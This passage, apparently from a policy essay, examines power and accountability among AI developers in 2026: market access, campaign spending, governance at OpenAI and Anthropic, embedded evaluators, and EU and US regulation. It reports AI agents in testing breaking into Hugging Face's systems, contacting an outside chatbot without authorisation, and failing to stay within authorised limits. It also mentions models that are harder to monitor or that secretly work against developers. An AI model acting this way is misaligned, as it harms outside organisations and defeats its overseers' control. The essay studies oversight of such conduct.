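Programmers who prefer OpenAI's models can use them elsewhere, so the direct harm to customers is probably small. The harm to Cursor is larger, because choice among models is a large part of what it sells. An independent company that sees this happen twice has reason to worry about which developer buys it, or to build its own model. That could make it harder to run a business that lets customers switch easily between developers, which helps keep developers competitive.

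Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has had no visible effect on rivals so far. Hugging Face runs the main website where developers publish open-weight models, and makes software that many people use to run them. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia was paying $12.93 billion and had promised to leave the site open. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep that promise, because it would depend less on its few largest customers if thousands of smaller organisations ran open models on its hardware.

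Other chip designers have more reason for concern, because Nvidia could make Hugging Face's software work best on its own chips without closing the site to anyone. Users might not notice, and to show it, someone would have to compare how quickly the software supported new chips from AMD or Google before and after the purchase.

### Models that help build their successors

A developer can also keep an AI model to itself and use it for research. This would raise the feedback rate f in the earlier model of a developer's lead.

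Developers report heavy internal use of their AI models. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate. The estimate is evidence that Anthropic has changed how it works, but it does not measure how much faster the research goes.

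The gain is probably smaller than the share of work suggests. Suppose coding takes up 40 per cent of a research project and AI makes the coding three times as fast. The project then takes 0.6 + 0.4/3 = 0.73 of the original time, so research speeds up by only 36 per cent. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap in ordinary software, where AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent (MIT Sloan, September 2026). Research also requires judgment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

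Faster research widens a lead only if rivals do not speed up as much. The leading developers all have capable models of their own, and a smaller company can rent a slightly older one. The advantage therefore depends on the gap between a developer's internal model and the best one its rivals can use. Restricting access for safety reasons can increase that gap, even if the developer does not want to hold rivals back. Public rankings, which show no developer pulling away, would not reveal such a gap.

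### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors have also tried to influence who writes the rules for AI. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The network's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It followed the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. A rival network, Public First, supports stricter AI rules.

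Official filings cover only part of the money. Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee reported raising only $50.3 million directly (HR NEWS, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, 2026). The network also includes a non-profit that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, 2026).

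The most expensive contest between them was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's transparency law for frontier AI developers. Federal records reviewed by Scripps News show that Think Big, part of Leading the Future, spent over $8 million against him. Public First spent $15 million to support him. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* puts spending by all the AI groups at over $27 million. With most votes counted, Micah Lasher had won with 39 per cent to Bores's 35 per cent.

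The AI groups that spent more therefore lost, and the money may not have decided the result at all. Lasher was the favourite. The retiring congressman and the state's governor both endorsed him, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave at least $10 million to support him. Some observers thought that the attacks had helped Bores by making him famous. Mukunda notes that Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, the AI safety bill that the industry opposed. His win therefore did not help Leading the Future if it spent its $8 million to keep the bill's supporters out of Congress. Lasher said after winning that he would not take his cues from either side's AI company.

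Both networks could claim successes in the November midterm elections. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published before officials had called every race.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected to Congress | 41 | 10 |
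| Success rate | 85% | 59% |

The success rates are a poor measure of what the money bought, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. An Intercept analysis, summarised by HR NEWS, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general elections. Most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million backing Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

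Fewer of the winning candidates were backed by Public First, but they may matter more for AI policy. They include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who each wrote a major state AI law. They might have won without Public First's help in a year that went well for Democrats.

Campaign money can also work through fear. Mukunda argues that every American politician now knows the industry will spend millions against a candidate it dislikes, so the industry can influence politicians without winning every race. This would be power over the agenda, and the evidence for it would be bills that nobody dared to introduce. Such bills are hard to count, but early signs suggest that politicians have not been deterred. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report that Democrats in Congress responded to the election by promising subpoenas and tougher oversight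 of technology companies. Sherrod Brown, whose earlier defeat was the model for the strategy, won a Senate seat in Ohio.

Donors on both sides may simply believe in the policies they support, and their spending is legal, but both sides can also be suspected of self-interest. Anthropic, for example, could gain from strict safety rules, as Stigler's theory of regulatory capture would predict.

### National rules in place of state laws

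The two networks disagree most about who should regulate AI. Leading the Future does not oppose all regulation. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) report in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that the group says Congress should take the lead. Like the Trump administration, it wants one national framework to override state laws (pre-emption). Many supporters of stricter rules want states to keep the power to set their own safeguards.

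In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that part by 99 votes to 1. Later that year, supporters tried and failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill. In December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some of the states' federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month, though in a weaker form than legislators had passed.

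In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to relieve developers of state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year ban and proposed a federal transparency standard instead.

There is a reasonable argument for pre-emption, since fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow, especially for small companies, and a model released in one state is available in all of them. The argument is much weaker when the proposal removes state laws without replacing them, as the ten-year ban would have done. A useful test of a company's motives is therefore whether it supports a federal law at least as strict as the state laws it wants to remove.

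The economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato argues in Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) that market power in AI can turn into the power to set rules. He thinks public authorities largely kept that power in earlier industrial eras, which is hard to reconcile with the East India Company's rule in Bengal. The fight over pre-emption gives his argument only limited support. Despite the president's support and a great deal of money, the industry was still arguing in November 2026 for a national law that Congress had not passed.

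### Effects and attempts

The state made the clearest change in who holds power. The Department of War removed a supplier that had set limits on military use, and it made it a standard condition that its other suppliers set no such limits. A rehearing could still reverse the designation, but even then the department could refuse to buy from a company whose terms it disliked.

Control of access has also had real but smaller effects. Mythos gave Anthropic influence with a government that was trying to punish it, and OpenAI's decision deprives Cursor of part of its product. Nvidia can now disadvantage its rivals through Hugging Face, but nobody has shown that it has done so. AI has changed how developers do research, but there is no public sign that it has widened any developer's lead.

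Campaign spending and the push for pre-emption are so far mostly attempts to gain or keep power. The money may have helped to defeat Bores, but it did not produce a Congress that is obviously friendlier to the industry. Many of the candidates who took it will sit in the new Congress, and a vote on a national AI law would be a better test of what the spending achieved than the election results.

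## Cases of accountability inside AI companies

Congress has not passed a national AI law, so much of the restraint on an American AI developer comes from its own directors, written promises and staff, and from the outside evaluators it agrees to admit. The best evidence about these checks comes from cases in which someone tried to use them. The results depended mostly on who judged the conduct, what they knew, what consequences they could impose, and who could overrule them.

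### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI's commercial arm and had a duty to the mission of benefiting humanity. Investors, including Microsoft, had no vote. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, telling the public only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had evidence about Altman's conduct that they did not disclose, so employees could not weigh it. Ilya Sutskever, a director and the company's chief scientist, later testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct. Another director, Helen Toner, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures.

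Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Many employees expected to sell shares soon at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and a collapse would have ended the sale. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

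Nobody had the legal power to overrule the board, but in selectorate theory's terms, Altman's winning coalition was the staff and Microsoft. The staff faced the same coordination problem as Singh's officers. Once most of their colleagues had signed the letter, anyone who stayed risked working for a company that most of the staff had left.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. That may be right, but OpenAI published only a summary of the review. The new directors who commissioned it also owed their seats to the agreement that brought Altman back, so they were not fully independent.

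### Two attorneys general and a lawsuit

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its non-profit's control of the company. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, enforce the law on charitable assets and could have gone to court to stop it. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. Under the final version, the non-profit appoints and removes the directors of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests.

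*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes a year-and-a-half investigation. Bonta said he had secured concessions on using charitable assets, prioritizing safety, and keeping OpenAI in California. Under Delaware's more specific conditions, a safety committee of the non-profit can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the company's directors may consider only the mission on safety questions.

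The attorneys general won these terms despite strong financial pressure, since SoftBank could have withheld billions of dollars if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. The deadline probably also helped them, because a long court case could have made OpenAI miss it. But most of the non-profit's directors also sit on the company's board, so to a large extent the company's directors supervise themselves. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, declined in November 2025 to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release. Its power to do so may still deter unsafe releases, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

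Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it, tried to undo the restructuring in court. He had sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had enriched themselves at a charity's expense. He sought Altman's removal and damages, which press reports put at $134 billion or $150 billion.

In May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge accepted the verdict at once. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jurors answered questions only about these limits and did not rule on Musk's accusations, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

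The court could have imposed far more than the 2023 board could, and it could compel testimony, which is how Sutskever's memo became public. But Musk was a poor guardian of the charity's interests. He owns a competitor, and OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had once proposed a for-profit structure himself, provided he kept control.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to protect its mission by giving power over its board to people who would not profit from its growth. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised on the arrangement as the company's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees serve one-year terms, choose their own successors and gradually gain the power to elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. In January 2026 they added Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, as a trustee (Anthropic,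 2026).

The Trust has appointed directors including Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. According to Anthropic, Narasimhan's appointment gave the Trust's appointees a majority on the board. There is no public record of the Trust removing a director or forcing the company to reverse a decision.

One of Anthropic's directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had appointed three of the six remaining directors. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, can break a tie, so he would have decided any vote that split evenly between the Trust's appointees and the other directors. The company must notify the trustees before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives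 them time to object through the directors they appointed.

Under Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, the Trust elects and removes a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, and employees receive shares that vote only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets these terms as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. If so, the outcome of a serious conflict between the trustees and Amodei would depend on the staff, as it did at OpenAI, but Anthropic's staff would have a formal vote.

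Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its choice of directors partly supports him. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have run large organisations, and Narasimhan knows a heavily regulated industry well, but neither is an AI researcher. They would need their own expert advisers to question the company's engineers effectively.

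### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary plan for matching safeguards to the abilities of its models. From 2023, the company promised to stop training more capable models if the necessary safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It committed instead to publishing regular risk reports and plans for improving safety.

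Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that stopping development would help nobody if competitors carried on. Anthropic also reasoned that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of development. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, approved of the extra reporting but warned that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

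Kaplan's argument is reasonable if a pause by one developer makes little difference to the others. But the possibility that competitors would not stop was as real in 2023 as in 2026, and a promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company that made it. The forum was also weak, because Anthropic's board had to consult the Trust before changing the policy but did not need its consent. The company could therefore release itself from its promise, the same problem that made English kings' promises hard to believe.

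### Staff who object

Employees often know more than directors or regulators, but one employee can do little to a company beyond embarrassing it and leaving. In July 2026 a staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, raised the question of how fast companies should develop AI. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years training models there and at OpenAI. According to Sharma and Monalisa in the Indian Express, he said neither company was acting responsibly and accused the industry of "gambling with our ...". Some researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of what he said. NDTV reports that Coxon left before his shares vested, so his warning probably cost him money.

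Within days Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for slower development and for independent evaluators inside AI companies. The timing suggests that the staff had some influence, although that summer's security incidents were also a reason to call for these measures. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators whatever other companies did, but not to slowing down alone. Mowshowitz concludes from the share filing that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

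Publicity has helped employees before. In 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI could cancel the vested shares of departing employees who refused to promise never to criticise it, and OpenAI gave up the practice. Since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has also barred frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to act. The law may not have covered Coxon, who trained models, and its list of recipients does not include outside evaluators.

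In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which reprints a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the three disclosed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, frightened employees are likely to tell evaluators less.

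### The Hugging Face incident and the pauses

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the website for open models. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

OpenAI investigated itself and gave evidence to METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit. All three published reports on 26 August. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, which is far more embarrassing than what companies usually disclose about unreleased systems. By contrast, METR (2026) noted at the top of its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the evaluation before publication. METR and Redwood could inform the public about the July attack but had no power to order OpenAI to change anything.

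OpenAI imposed the consequences on itself. In August it announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. In late September, after an agent in training made unauthorised contact with an outside chatbot, the company announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

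Anthropic's models got into the real systems of outside organisations during tests, and METR was investigating those cases in October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

These pauses are evidence that managers will sometimes give up revenue for safety. The shelved release is the strongest case, because OpenAI had a finished product to sell and rivals close behind. But the managers who ordered the pauses could also end them, and OpenAI said it would resume training once it was itself confident in the new safeguards. The Federal Trade Commission and a US senator were also investigating the company, so it had outside reasons to be careful too.

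On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI, a year after saying his negotiations would ensure that safety had priority at the company. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he blamed the attack on a culture that puts growth above safety and called it one of 80 known incidents. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he considers risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that he had singled it out over a problem that every major developer has found. The problem may be that widespread, but the reply does not address his charge that OpenAI missed earlier warning signs.

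### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test a model shortly before its release. The safety organisation Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo proposes placing evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. It does this kind of work and so benefits from demand for it, but the July attack supports its point about timing.

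Amodei promised such access on 12 September, and Altman promised to match it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that by mid-October a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic had also hired the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly and with which it already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, whose buyer, Nvidia, has agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

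OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, the day of Bonta's lawsuit. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | Subject | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
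| Goodfire | How models change during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Two separate assessments |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |

The assessors can see unfinished models, source code and training data, much more than METR had in June, but they have less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be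 enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a voluntary White House accord and did not mention the earlier, stronger promise. He is right on the published terms, although the four-month pilot could still grow into what Altman described.

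The most useful term may be OpenAI's agreement that Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential. If OpenAI withholds something important, readers of Apollo's report should at least learn that the assessment was incomplete. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that such programmes may achieve little if the findings don't influence decisions. None of the announced terms lets an assessor stop a training run or a release. As of December 2026, no assessor had publicly objected to a model that OpenAI wanted to sell, which would be the programme's hardest test.

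### Money, staff and competitors

None of these internal checks has yet imposed a lasting decision on a chief executive who opposed it. OpenAI's board tried, but lost to investors and staff within a week, and Anthropic's trustees have not publicly tried. The pauses and the decisions to admit evaluators achieved more, but the chief executives chose them, so they are better examples of what Bovens calls accountability as a virtue than of accountability as a mechanism. The attorneys general did change OpenAI's plans against its wishes, which they could do because they were outside the company and could take it to court.

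Staff decided the result at OpenAI in 2023, and at Anthropic they may have hastened the promise of evaluators. They are therefore the most powerful check inside either company, but an unreliable one. In 2023, OpenAI employees' jobs and shares depended on keeping the chief executive, whereas an employee who wants slower development must ask colleagues to risk the value of their shares.

Competition limits how long a voluntary pause can last. If a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a two-week pause uses up about 15 per cent of its lead, while a six-month pause leaves it three months behind. Such a developer could keep its lead through pauses as long as those of 2026, but if a problem took half a year to fix, it would have to accept second place or persuade its rivals to stop too.

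## Cases of public accountability through law, regulators, courts and voters

A developer that pauses alone would fall behind its rivals, but it has less to lose if the law makes them pause too. Governments can also demand documents, question executives under oath and impose penalties, whether or not a company's managers agree. By December 2026 several governments had begun to use such powers on AI developers, mostly to seek information.

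The table compares the main mechanisms. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the European Union's AI Act against model developers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency for consumer protection and competition.

| Mechanism | Who reports, and to whom | What the forum can demand | Who judges | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, to the AI Office | Documents, access to the model, corrections | European Commission, with appeal to the EU's courts | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal from the market |
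| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers, to the state's emergency services office | A public safety plan, incident reports within 15 days | State courts, if the attorney general sues | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers, to an office in the state's financial regulator | A public safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours | State courts, if the attorney general sues | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
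| FTC investigation | Companies and their executives, to the FTC | Documents and testimony | The FTC and federal courts | Orders to change conduct; fines mainly for breaking an order |
| Legislative inquiry | Witnesses, to a committee | Documents and testimony | The committee and the public | Bad publicity, new laws |
| White House accord | Internal teams and outside auditors, to a committee of the company's own board | Whatever the board committee asks for | The same committee | None in law |
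| China's generative AI rules | Providers of public services, to the Cyberspace Administration | Security assessments, details of algorithms | The same agency | Suspension of the service, penalties under other laws |

### The European Union starts asking

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that every developer of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control. The AI Office can ask for technical documents, test models and demand corrections. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can also restrict the sale of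 a model or have the model withdrawn or recalled.

The AI Office sent its first formal questions within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* to 24 August. The office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent a separate set of questions to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the office.

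In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission had not announced any fine under these powers by then. An open letter from three campaigning organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow up with the Commission's stronger powers, which range from testing models to removing them from the market.

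The letter also raised the common objection to public regulation that officials know too little to judge developers' claims. The most demanding duties in the AI Act rely on developers' descriptions of their own models, and the letter called for the EU to develop ways to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has recruited some of the expertise it needs. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and that a panel of 60 independent experts supports it. The Commission has also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

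Outside experts can tell the Commission whether an answer is plausible, but someone inside the company is more likely to notice that it leaves something out. The whistleblower channel may therefore be more useful than a larger panel of experts. The Commission could also learn more by testing a model itself, and the threat of a test gives developers a reason to answer accurately.

### What a fine of 3 per cent would deter

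The largest fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, for which the maximum fine equals about 11 days' revenue. Because the calculation uses the previous year's turnover, the fine is a smaller share of current revenue for companies that are growing fast. If a company's revenue has tripled since then, the maximum fine is less than four days of current revenue.

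In the earlier models, a penalty deters an abuse when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain. Suppose a safety assessment would delay a new model by 30 days and cost the company 10 per cent of its revenue over that period. Skipping the assessment would save the company 3 days' revenue. The maximum fine equals 10.95 days' revenue, so it is enough if the chance of having to pay it is above 3/10.95, or about 27 per cent. If the delay would cost half of the company's revenue, skipping the assessment would save 15 days' revenue, and the maximum fine would be too small even if the company were certain to pay it.

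Measuring everything in revenue makes the fine look weaker than it is, because a fine comes entirely out of profit, whereas a company that loses sales also spends less on running its models. If the company keeps half of each extra euro of sales, the gain in the second example falls to 7.5 days' revenue, and the fine deters if the chance of being fined is above 68 per cent. That chance is still high, given that the regulator has not yet imposed a fine.

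Exclusion from the market could cost a company much more than a fine. If it earns 20 per cent of its revenue in the EU, losing those sales for about 55 days (10.95/0.2) costs as much as the maximum fine of 10.95 days' total revenue, and losing them for a year costs 73 days' total revenue. The loss also grows until the company complies, whereas a company willing to pay a fine can carry on as before. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, lists the power to restrict access alongside the power to fine, but restricting access is probably the more important power.

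Restricting a model would hurt the Commission politically, because European businesses would lose a tool they rely on. A restriction would also have little effect on a developer that keeps its best model for its own research outside Europe, and it would not remove copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

American pressure may make the Commission hesitate over fines too. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that when the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and said the EU would pay a very big price. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI argued that the first three to six months of enforcement would set the tone for years. If she is right, developers will draw conclusions from the Commission's restraint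 in that period.

### State laws in America

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places most of its duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety plan and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and inform the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents. They must also send the office regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This duty applies even to models that are never sold, which a threat to restrict sales cannot cover.

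SB 53's penalties are very small for the companies it covers. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes, while a fine of 3 per cent of its turnover would be $600 million. Penalties for several violations could add up, but SB 53 relies more on publicity and on the information the state receives. The California attorney general's lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's penalties.

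The law's definition of a critical safety incident also has gaps. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an AI agent that broke into a government website and read private files would not qualify on that ground. It might qualify on another, for example if the agent deceived its developer in a way that showed an increased risk of catastrophe, but a company could reasonably argue otherwise.

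New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but requires incident reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and it creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to receive them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no record yet. The legislature's original version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of the prohibition and a 90% cut in the maximum penalties.

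Critics often say that such rules favour established companies, so both states exempted smaller firms from most of the duties. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are therefore poor examples of Stigler's theory, because large firms bear most of the costs. However, an exempt company with modest revenue and a wealthy backer could still train a dangerous model.

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with who should check AI systems. An early version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and a certified developer could have used its certificate as a defence if sued over harm. If developers choose and pay their certifiers, the most lenient one may attract the most business, and the defence would then protect companies that had passed an easy test. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, through which people could report misconduct. The register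 would help only if somebody investigated the reports and could bar an auditor from working.

### A promise at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump, OpenAI's president and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the one-page text. Each company promises controls on what its models can do, including some to stop them from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Under the accord, an internal team checks that the controls work, an independent auditor assesses them, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

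Supporters think the accord raises standards without waiting for Congress. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's AI adviser David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start". Companies can also change voluntary standards faster than legislatures can amend laws, which is useful when the risks are new.

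Trump called the accord "morally binding", a description that drew criticism because nobody can enforce the accord. A Newsweek commentary, summarised by Newsroom America, argued that morality is a poor way to regulate frontier AI. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the text neither provides for a government-appointed auditor nor specifies how to test a model, so each company can choose its own auditor and testing method. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

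In Bovens's terms, the accord provides for information and judgement, but the forum is a committee of the company being judged. It had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its outside assessors in November. It might also become enforceable indirectly. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it could face a deception case. But the FTC would have to be willing to bring one against companies that the president had praised for signing.

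The complaint about favouring incumbents is stronger against the federal framework than against the state laws. In August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies about the federal approach to frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the government did not publish its rulebook. Small developers cannot easily comply with or object to rules they have not seen. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish the framework and argued that the public must be able to oversee the government's oversight of AI. Publishing it would do the government little harm if any parts that reveal security weaknesses stayed secret.

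### China's permission system

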